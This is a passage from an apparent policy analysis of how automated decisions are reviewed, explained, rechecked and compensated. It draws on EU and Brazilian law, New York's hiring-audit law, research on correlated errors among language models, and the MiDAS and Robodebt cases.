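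Which decisions a reviewer samples can matter more than how many. The marketplace's 2,500 wrongful suspensions are only 0.025 percent of its 10 million monthly decisions, well within the 0.1 percent standard if all decisions are counted. But one in 20 of the sellers it suspends is honest. A sample of 3,000 from all decisions would include only about 15 adverse ones. A sample of 3,000 from the 50,000 adverse decisions would include about 150 errors, enough to estimate the 5 percent error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. An operator that reports a very low error rate should therefore state which decisions it used as the denominator.

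Small groups need samples of their own. If a sample of 3,000 includes 30 sellers from one country and the system judged all 30 correctly, the reviewer can conclude only that its error rate for that country is below about 10 percent.

All this assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong decision in the sample. A reviewer who notices only half of them would need about 6,000 clean decisions instead of 3,000. Since the platform's records rarely show whether a suspended seller was honest, the reviewer should ask the sampled sellers for invoices and delivery receipts. The platform could also let a small random group of flagged sellers keep trading while it holds their payouts, and see how many prove honest. It would lose some money to real fraudsters, but it would get evidence that the old files can't provide.

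Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. Constructed test cases are better for finding such faults. In the scorecard example, the reviewer should try a seller who has no orders yet, because the corrected rule would divide the number of complaints by zero.

### Trade secrets and the duty to explain

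Operators often refuse to reveal their logic because competitors could copy it or fraudsters could exploit it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the concern about competitors on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

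*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

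This kind of explanation can expose a fault by itself. If the marketplace told the seller with 1,000 orders that five complaints instead of six would have saved the account, the seller would see that the rule ignored the number of orders.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed what it would take to check the score:

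- the customer's data
- the formula
- the value given to each factor
- the intervals within which that value stays the same
- a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after

This is close to what an independent reviewer needs. Under the Court's ruling, a company cannot rely on secrecy alone to keep a regulator or judge from examining the logic when somebody asks for an explanation. The Court did not order companies to give all of this information to customers, and its ruling does not require anyone to examine a whole system.

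National regulators had already asked for more than a list of data types. Mike describes how Sweden's authority fined the payments company Klarna in March 2022, partly because its privacy notice did not state which circumstances always led to a refusal. A marketplace would have good reason to worry that fraudsters would use a list of such circumstances. It could tell each seller why they were suspended and show the full set of thresholds only to the reviewer.

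In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law letting public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone, but only because the law included safeguards. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose working principles it must keep secret, or on one that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A French tax office therefore could not let a fraud model retrain itself without that control and approval, then act on its results alone.

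The Council did not treat explanation as a replacement for human review. When someone contests a decision, the authority must decide again without relying only on the algorithm. The conditions apply only to public authorities, so they would not bind a marketplace or a bank.

Brazil comes closer to using logic review as a substitute for human review, since it gives people no right to a human reviewer. Article 20 of the LGPD, *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*, requires companies to explain their criteria on request, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds the explanation on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is a sensible but narrow response to secrecy. The authority may choose not to audit, and an audit would probably not cover the scorecard's missing percentage, because it harms busy sellers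 rather than people of a particular race or sex.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software every year for differences by sex and race, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The main measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

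For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the audits and required applicant notices of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer that gives the software's score slightly less weight than some other factor may not be covered, so two companies can use the same product when only one of them needs an audit. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover.

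Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This may mean the software was fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. A discrimination suit could cost far more than the fine for violating the law, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found serious weaknesses. Applicants' sex or race was often missing, some auditors used test data instead of real applications, and the measures did not match how employers used the tools. Many tools could fall below the 0.8 mark once the researchers allowed for the missing data.

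Suppose software selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, so the impact ratio is 34% ÷ 40% = 0.85. It also selects 60 of another 300 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 300 were women, the selection rate for women would fall to 400 out of 1,300, or about 31 percent, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.77.

For software that gives scores, the bias measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

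The city has done little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, on the agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, so enforcement may improve.

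Even a stricter agency could not use this law to make an employer repair a biased tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no legal obligation when an audit finds a disparity. State law may create pressure instead. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to expressly recognise discrimination claims based on a practice's effect, even when nobody intended to discriminate. An employer that publishes a poor ratio and keeps using the tool would give applicants evidence for such a claim. The employer therefore has a reason to repair the tool, but also to argue that the audit law never applied to it.

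The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them. A stronger rule would bar the marketplace from using a faulty condition again until the reviewer had confirmed the repair.

New York's results are evidence against letting operators decide whether a review is necessary, who carries it out and whether anyone sees it. They are much weaker evidence against logic review itself, because the law requires little more than a few ratios from auditors, and typically neither the employer nor the auditor has direct access to the vendor's software.

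### Where a logic review falls short

A reviewer can approve a rule that later produces wrong decisions because the data are wrong. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman wrongly refused housing assistance, had been confused with someone who had a criminal record. Refusing people with certain convictions may have been lawful, and reading that rule would not have revealed the mistake. On the marketplace, if a courier company stopped sending delivery confirmations for a week, a reasonable rule about undelivered orders could suspend 300 honest sellers. A sample taken in March cannot reveal that a data feed breaks in April, so the operator also needs a continuous check, such as an alarm when the share of orders without confirmation doubles in a day.

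An auditor who depends on the operator for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. New York requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still selects and pays them. The Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors who have recently sold the platform related services, and limits how long one firm may audit the same platform. The platform still chooses the firm. Having a regulator assign the auditor and collect the fee from the operator would be safer. But the quality of the work matters as much as who pays for it. The New York agency took no fees from the employers it checked, yet it missed at least 16 potential problems, partly because it did not follow its own procedures or consult the city's technology office.

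A closed-loop decision system can also change right after a review. If the marketplace retrains its model every month, an annual audit covers one version in twelve. Repeating the full review for every version would be expensive, but the operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine only those with different results. If 300 of 100,000 cases differ, someone can read them all in about 100 hours, for 4,000 euros. If 10,000 differ, the new version should go back to the independent reviewer before it suspends anyone. This comparison cannot show how sellers will react to the new version, or how its decisions will alter the data for the next one, so the reviewer should still draw a fresh sample of recent suspensions every few months.

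Finally, a logic review does not restore anyone's account. It may produce a list of 600 sellers affected by the wrong threshold, but the platform still has to reopen their cases, and a seller who lost an account through a one-off error won't be on the list. The review also does not replace the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR requires when a company relies on contract or consent for a fully automated decision.

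## Rechecking a contested decision by machine

When a decision rests on a wrong entry in one person's file and nobody is going to look at the case, the operator can offer a machine recheck, in which software examines the decision again. A thorough recheck has five steps:

1. The person sees the data behind the decision.
2. The operator corrects any errors in the data.
3. The person learns what change would alter the outcome.
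4. The person submits new evidence.
5. The same system or a different one decides the case again.

### One credit refusal

In an invented example, a Brazilian lender's software starts every applicant at 30 points. It adds 5 points for each 1,000 reais of monthly income and 4 for each full year in the current job, and subtracts 20 for each unpaid debt. Anyone with at least 60 points gets the loan. One applicant, Ana, has 34 points, so the lender refuses her.

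Ana asks for her data, and the lender sends three entries: an income of 4,000 reais, one year in her job and one unpaid debt. She sees the mistake at once, because she paid the debt two years ago. A letter that mentioned only a low score would not have shown her the error. She uploads the receipt, the lender's software confirms the payment with the creditor, and her score rises to 54.

The lender should also report the correction to the credit bureau that supplied the entry, or the next lender may refuse Ana for the same reason. Under the GDPR's preamble, quoted in the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023), companies should also correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate. One such factor might be a creditor's delay in reporting repayments. If the lender trains its model on past applications, it needs to correct Ana's entry in the training data too.

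Ana is still 6 points short, so she asks what would change the result. Lyons and colleagues describe a "flipset", a list of changes a person could make to reverse a model's prediction. They also report a distinction between recourse, where the decision was correct and the applicant has to change something, and an appeal, where the data were faulty or incomplete. The lender should deal with the appeal first. Before it removed the debt, Ana was 26 points short, and the lender might have advised her to earn 5,200 reais more a month, or to earn 1,200 reais more and pay a debt she had already paid. Now earning 1,200 reais more a month would be enough.

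Some changes are harder for one applicant than for another. Gallé (2018), in *What Can I Do Now?*, lets applicants put their own cost on each change. If *v* is the applicant's data, the software looks for altered data *v′* that the model would approve, at the lowest total cost:

*d*(*v*, *v′*) = Σ *dᵢ*(*vᵢ*, *v′ᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* measures how hard it is to change one entry, and it is infinite for impossible changes such as getting younger. Ana could earn 1,200 reais more a month, stay in her job for two more years, or stay for one more year and earn 400 reais more a month. If she finds a year's wait as hard as earning an extra 500 reais a month, these options score 1,200, 1,000 and 900, so the last is the easiest.

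Gallé tried the method on a public set of German credit records, as a proof of concept without real applicants. The model in the test misclassified about a quarter of the people, some of whom would have needed an appeal rather than advice on satisfying a mistaken model. The lender should also work out the changes by running the model it actually uses, since a simplified explanation may not reflect how that model decides. If the lender retrains the model every month, Ana could follow the advice for a year and still be refused. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, though it might then make a few loans that the newer model would refuse.

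But Ana may not have to wait. The lender counted only her salary and missed the 1,500 reais a month she also earns as a freelance translator. She sends tax returns and bank statements, and the lender adds the income.

| Data given to the model | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 34 | Refused |
| Original data, run again | 34 | Refused |
| Debt removed | 54 | Refused |
| Debt removed and freelance income added | 61.5 | Approved |

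A fixed model given the same data returns the same score, so rerunning it on that data cannot correct an error. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may give a different answer the second time, but only by chance, and the next applicant may not get the same result. Ana's lender could use the same model again because the fault was in the data. If the model had no input for freelance income, her score would stay at 54 however many bank statements she sent, and she would need a different system.

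### When a second model repeats the mistake

Suppose a lender buys a second model, and each model is wrong in 5 percent of 10,000 loan decisions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases, or about 25 decisions. If the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 percent, or 300 decisions.

| Result for 10,000 decisions | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% of mistakes |
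|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| The models disagree | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |

A disagreement doesn't show which model is right. If the second model's answer replaced the first's, 5 percent of the decisions would still be wrong, though partly for different applicants. The second model is more useful for finding cases that need new evidence or review by a person. If the models' errors are independent, the disagreements include 475 of the first model's 500 mistakes. If the second model repeats 300 of those mistakes, the disagreements include only 200, and 300 applicants have a wrong decision confirmed. The models also agree more often when they share errors, in 96 percent of cases instead of 90.5, so an operator who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse pair.

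Errors by language models from different companies are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Unlike the 60 percent in the loan example, this figure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong models always agree, so the lender needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is.

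Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate second model may therefore be less independent than the lender hopes. Applying elsewhere may not help a rejected applicant either. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 percent would have got none.

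Rechecking a decision by a majority vote of several models does not reliably correct errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

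Two systems with different designs can also fail together because they use the same data. Any model that uses the credit bureau's file would count Ana's unpaid debt against her. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about online platforms, where the second review of a removed post uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. Human reviewers can fail together in this way too. For a recheck, a new source of data, such as Ana's bank transactions, may help more than a new model.

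A lender can measure how often a second system repeats the first system's mistakes. It could give the second system the data from 200 old decisions that later proved wrong. If the second system repeats 120 of the mistakes, the rate is 60 percent. The true rate may be higher, because the errors nobody has found yet are probably the ones that both systems make.

### Language models that decide appeals

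The most detailed recent evidence comes from seller appeals at a large online marketplace. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), two of whom work at Amazon, describe a system they built for appeals that one human reviewer has rejected and a second would normally re-examine. According to the paper, second reviewers often reverse a rejection because they make extra checks, such as looking up a supplier or testing whether an invoice is genuine, rather than because they reason better about the same file.

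The system therefore retrieves similar past appeals, lists the checks that resolved them, and searches the seller's file for evidence on each one. If crucial evidence is missing, such as the original purchase invoice, the system requests it. In a first test, a plain language model matched the second reviewers' decisions 70.8 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5 percent when the model could request more information, and to 95.8 percent with the full system. The test probably covered only about 25 cases, so the exact percentages mean little, but the improvement fits the explanation about missing checks.

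The full system then ran on 136 live appeals from January 2026 and matched the reviewers in 132. It sent back four, or about 3 percent, for more information. The published figures imply that it approved 47 appeals, all of which the reviewers also approved, and rejected 85, including one from a seller whom the reviewers reinstated. A marketplace could therefore let the software grant appeals and have people examine the rest, which here would have left staff with 89 cases instead of 136. The risk is still uncertain, since 47 correct approvals are compatible with a true error rate among approvals of up to about 6 percent. The reviewers may also have been wrong in some cases where the software agreed with them.

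Meta has gone further with much less published evidence. According to Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026), Meta announced in March that AI would decide more account bans and handle the appeals. That month, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who taught English online from Portugal to nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas en Facebook* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition whose demands include human review of appeals.

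Meta told reporters that its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts they asked about. The new tools may well be better at ordinary moderation, but the 13 percent figure doesn't show how many wrongful bans a recheck reverses. That is the relevant figure for appeals, because people appeal mostly when they think the software was wrong. A recheck also needs new information. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, suggested letting users submit written explanations and telling them when Meta had used AI.

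A system that passes hard cases to people must also recognise which ones are hard. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested this on tasks that included loan approval and content moderation. Some language models overestimated their own accuracy and passed on too few cases, while others underestimated it and passed on too many. Training on worked examples of the reasoning brought their choices close to the best possible, even on kinds of tasks not used in training. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead trains a separate model to predict, from a language model's output, when its moderation decisions are likely to be wrong. Operators should test either method on old appeals with known outcomes before relying on it.

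### Brazil and the Digital Services Act

Brazil lets a company make a decision and review it if contested, all without involving a person. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas*, a notice from the state technology company, confirmed this on 2 October 2019, the day Congress let stand the president's veto of a requirement for human review.

ANPD (2025), Brazil's data protection authority, summarised the arguments from its public consultation on the subject. Supporters of machine review said that human reviewers are expensive, are hard for companies to fit into automated processes, and have biases of their own, including a tendency to trust the software. Others wanted a person to review decisions with serious consequences, such as a credit refusal or the loss of a job, and decisions that showed signs of discrimination or that the company couldn't explain. More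 than half of the 124 participants answered on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data, so the number of replies on each side is weak evidence of what the public wants.

One reply recorded by ANPD took a middle position, that the law doesn't require a human reviewer but does require someone or something to analyse the person's arguments. This seems the best reading of a right to "review". On this reading, Ana's lender could use software throughout, but could not satisfy the law by rerunning the original data.

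The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about complaints to online platforms. Article 20(6), as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule applies to deleted comments as well as closed accounts.

How much the staff must do is disputed. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that people need to supervise the complaint system but not read every complaint, because the law's preamble makes the "systems" subject to human review. They also doubt that reading everything would help, since YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked moderators tend to approve the software's decisions. They prefer a smaller, better-paid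 staff that examines representative samples and uses the results to improve the software.

The argument about quality is strong, but the legal argument is weaker. Article 20(6) covers how platforms take "decisions", and if software alone reads and rejects a complaint, it is hard to see what the decision was based on other than software. There are also fewer complaints than the number of removals suggests. Maynard counted 45.3 million complaints to very large platforms in half a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes per complaint would take about 21,000 people, and a complaint about a single comment should take far less time. That is expensive, but Verfassungsblog gives a figure of 15,000 moderators for Facebook alone.

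Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose a whole account. They think these people should be able to appeal to a human who can discuss the case with them, except in a few cases such as spam accounts. On either reading of the law, then, someone like Hanson should have reached a person. Because she ran her business from Portugal, Meta would struggle to reconcile a fully automated rejection with Article 20(6).

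Ana would also have stronger rights in the EU. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, consumers should be able to obtain human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. In the directive's text, reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer, this intervention includes a clear explanation, a chance for consumers to give their point of view, and a review. A European lender could still offer the machine recheck first. The recheck would have approved Ana's loan without using a reviewer's time, and applicants it refused again could then ask for a person.

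## Compensating people for wrong decisions

A recheck may get Ana her loan, but it doesn't repay what she lost in the meantime, such as the deposit on a flat she could no longer rent. Money can make up for some of these losses. She might claim damages under a data protection law or the rules on defective products, or apply to a no-fault fund if one existed. The operator could also automatically pay a fixed amount after a measurable event, such as a suspension lasting more than a day. A regulator's fine, such as Uber's, would not help her because it goes to the state.

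### Damages under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR, quoted in the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), entitles people to compensation for damage they suffer because a company broke the regulation. The claimant must prove the infringement, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence, because the company is liable unless it proves it was in no way responsible. If two companies are responsible for the same processing, as a credit bureau and a lender may be, the claimant can recover the whole loss from either.

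*Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (Arpali, 2026) explains that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to money. Suppose the invented marketplace suspends two sellers without human involvement or a valid exception under Article 22. One is honest and loses 600 euros in sales, while the other is a fraudster. The platform has violated both sellers' rights, but a reviewer would have confirmed the fraudster's suspension, so a court would probably find that the missing review caused the fraudster no loss. The honest seller has a better claim but may have to show that a competent reviewer would have lifted the suspension.

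The GDPR also covers non-material damage, such as distress. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice counts the mere loss of control over personal data as damage. The EU's Court of Justice accepts negative feelings too, but Freshfields notes that claimants must prove both the feelings and their consequences. According to SCC Online (2026), the Court added in March 2026 that uncertainty about whether a company has processed someone's data can qualify, subject to conditions.

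German courts have disagreed about what this means for credit scores. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, applies the test from the SCHUFA ruling and presumes that businesses that pay for scores rely on them, unless the bureau proves otherwise. Under another ruling, Gesetze Bayern's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. But in a case published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a court dismissed a borrower's claim because it rested on suspicions and poorly documented effects. The need for stronger evidence is a serious obstacle, since lenders often don't tell applicants how much a score counted.

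Awards can also be too small to justify a lawsuit. The EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay one person 400 euros for unlawfully transferring data to the United States, and Mondaq reports that the case went to appeal. According to Freshfields, committing several infringements in the same processing does not by itself increase the award. A driver unlawfully suspended by software would therefore not automatically get more if the company also failed to inform them. Article 82 works best for someone with a large, well-documented loss, such as a month's earnings.

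### Product liability and no-fault funds

Someone injured by a defective product can usually claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A new EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly applies this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must also consider how the product may change if it keeps learning after it is sold.

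The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient injured by a faulty insulin pump could claim under it, as could a pedestrian hit by a car with defective braking software. A seller who loses trade during a suspension could not, because the loss is purely financial, and neither could Ana for her refused loan.

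The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that might have helped with some of these other losses. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For financial losses outside the GDPR, people therefore depend mainly on contracts and national law.

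A no-fault fund pays for a defined harm whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation for those injuries. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. Its rules include a table of injuries and time limits within which a listed vaccine is presumed to be the cause, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction. This avoids a long argument about causes, though the claimant still needs medical records.

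In the marketplace example, 2,500 sellers a month lose 600 euros each through wrongful suspensions. A levy of 15 cents on each of the platform's 10 million monthly decisions would raise the 1.5 million euros needed to compensate them all. To charge careless platforms more than careful ones, the fund would need each platform's error rate, which it could estimate by reviewing a sample of suspensions. Reviewing 3,000 of this platform's 50,000 monthly suspensions would cost 40,000 euros and show that about 5 percent were wrong. That would be enough to set the platform's contribution roughly, but not to identify which of the other 47,000 sellers should receive compensation.

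### Payments triggered by an event

The main difficulty with compensating people instead of reviewing their cases is that someone must first find out which people the system wronged, and this usually takes the same work as a review. The operator can avoid this work only by tying the payment to an event that a computer can detect.

British broadband companies compensate customers automatically under a voluntary scheme that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, introduced in 2019. If a company has not repaired a failed service after two full working days, the customer receives a daily credit, initially 8 pounds. Companies also make fixed payments for missed engineer appointments, initially 25 pounds, and for late installations. The amounts rise with inflation. Once customers have reported the fault, they do not need to apply for the money. In 2017, before the scheme began, Ofcom estimated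 that people received money in only about one in seven of these cases.

Airline passengers in the EU also have a right to fixed sums, but they normally have to claim them. A 2004 regulation set payments of 250 to 600 euros, depending on the length of the flight, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Airlines and passengers often argue about that exception, for instance over whether a technical fault counts. A payment rule keeps administrative costs low only if it leaves little room for such disputes.

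Suppose the marketplace stops reviewing suspensions and instead pays 50 euros to every seller with a verified identity whose account stays suspended for more than a day. Of the 50,000 sellers it suspends each month, 15,000 qualify, including all 2,500 honest ones. The payments total 750,000 euros a month, more than it would cost to review every suspension.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Effect for the 2,500 honest sellers |
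|---|---|---|
| Review contested suspensions | 67,000 euros | 500 are reinstated, which prevents 300,000 euros of losses |
| Review all suspensions | 667,000 euros | 1,250 are reinstated, which prevents 750,000 euros of losses |
| Pay 50 euros after one day, with no review | 750,000 euros | All stay suspended and receive 125,000 euros in total |

The other 625,000 euros would go to 12,500 sellers the platform had rightly suspended. Fraudsters would also learn to exploit the rule, since someone who got 100 verified accounts suspended would collect 5,000 euros.

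The broadband scheme avoids this because nearly everyone whose line stays dead for days has suffered the harm it is meant to compensate. Whether to pay without checking depends on the share of recipients who deserve the money, *q*, the payment, *P*, and the cost of a check, *c*. Ignoring reviewers' mistakes, automatic payment is cheaper if

(1 − *q*) · *P* < *c*

With a payment of 50 euros and a check costing 13.33 euros, *q* must be above about 73 percent to justify automatic payment. On the marketplace it is 17 percent. If reviewers miss many deserving people, a somewhat lower share than 73 percent could be enough, but hardly one as low as 17 percent.

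A late review would be a better trigger for compensation. The platform could promise to review every contested suspension within 24 hours and credit the seller with 50 euros if it missed the deadline. If it were late in 200 of 5,000 cases a month, it would owe at most 10,000 euros. To keep the money from fraudsters, it could add the credit to the seller's frozen balance and release it only if the seller is reinstated. Staff would still review the cases, and the payments would give the platform a reason to employ enough reviewers.

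Paying only sellers whose suspensions the platform reverses is also cheap, but each reversal then costs the platform money, so managers may press reviewers to confirm doubtful decisions. Honest sellers who never appeal, or whose appeals are wrongly rejected, get nothing.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud and, from October 2013 to August 2015, to decide many of the cases without any staff involvement. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that the state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and that its auditor had found the agency was failing to collect fraud penalties. Within about a year of the system's launch, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million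 to more than $69 million.

Part of the trouble came from averaging wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, but a person's right to benefits depends on the wages for each week. Suppose someone earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives $600 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden seven weeks of wages.

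The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to Grant Bauserman, who had collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused Bauserman of misleading it and demanded $19,910. Bauserman protested on time through the agency's website and sent information, but the agency seized Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that there had been no fraud and that Bauserman had been eligible all along, and later returned the money.

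The final figures on MiDAS are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which was published when the agency had examined only some of the cases.

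In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They no longer faced a fraud penalty but might still have had to repay the benefits. In an earlier batch of cases that staff had some part in, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals to averaged wages.

The full review, which included findings that people had appealed, covered 49,910 people, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds returned what the state had taken but did not compensate people for the consequences, and Carr reports that many people spent their refunds on legal fees for their appeals. Bauserman and others had sued for damages in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court applied a time limit that excluded anyone whose money the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015 (State of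 Michigan, 2022). The system had been deciding cases for about 17 months before that cutoff. In July 2022 the court held that the plaintiffs could seek money for a violation of the state constitution, and the two sides agreed on a $20 million settlement that October.

A judge approved the agreement in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automated accusations. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced payments for the first quarter of that year. According to Bridge Michigan, about 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer said that all of them would recover more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event would receive substantially more. The people excluded by the time limit got refunds but no share of the settlement.

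Having a person check all 40,195 computer-only findings would have cost about $540,000, at 20 minutes per finding and $40 an hour. That is less than 3 percent of the settlement. But human review would not have been enough, because 44 percent of the findings that involved an investigator were also reversed. Investigators may have received harder cases, so comparing this rate with the one for computer-only findings doesn't show exactly how much they helped. An independent review of the system's logic would have had a good chance of finding the averaging fault. Anyone could have exposed it by testing the system with a made-up claimant who worked for half a quarter.

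### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. The Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what they had declared when claiming benefits. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method and government lawyers had warned against it.

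When many wrong decisions have the same cause, operators can compensate people without examining every case from the beginning. The court does not give an error rate like Michigan's, because the method itself was unlawful. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for a debt that rested only on averaged income. Some people did owe something once officials recalculated their debts from actual earnings, but the original demands could be shown to be invalid without investigating all 433,000 people. The government could identify those affected from its own records, and the marketplace could do the same for the sellers suspended because a programmer left out a percentage.

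The first settlement compensated people mainly for the loss of money. In June 2021, a court approved A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, including legal costs. Services Australia (2022), the agency that pays benefits, explained that people received more if they had repaid more and had been without their money for longer. A computer can apply such a formula cheaply, but the formula does not distinguish someone who could spare A$2,000 from someone who missed the rent.

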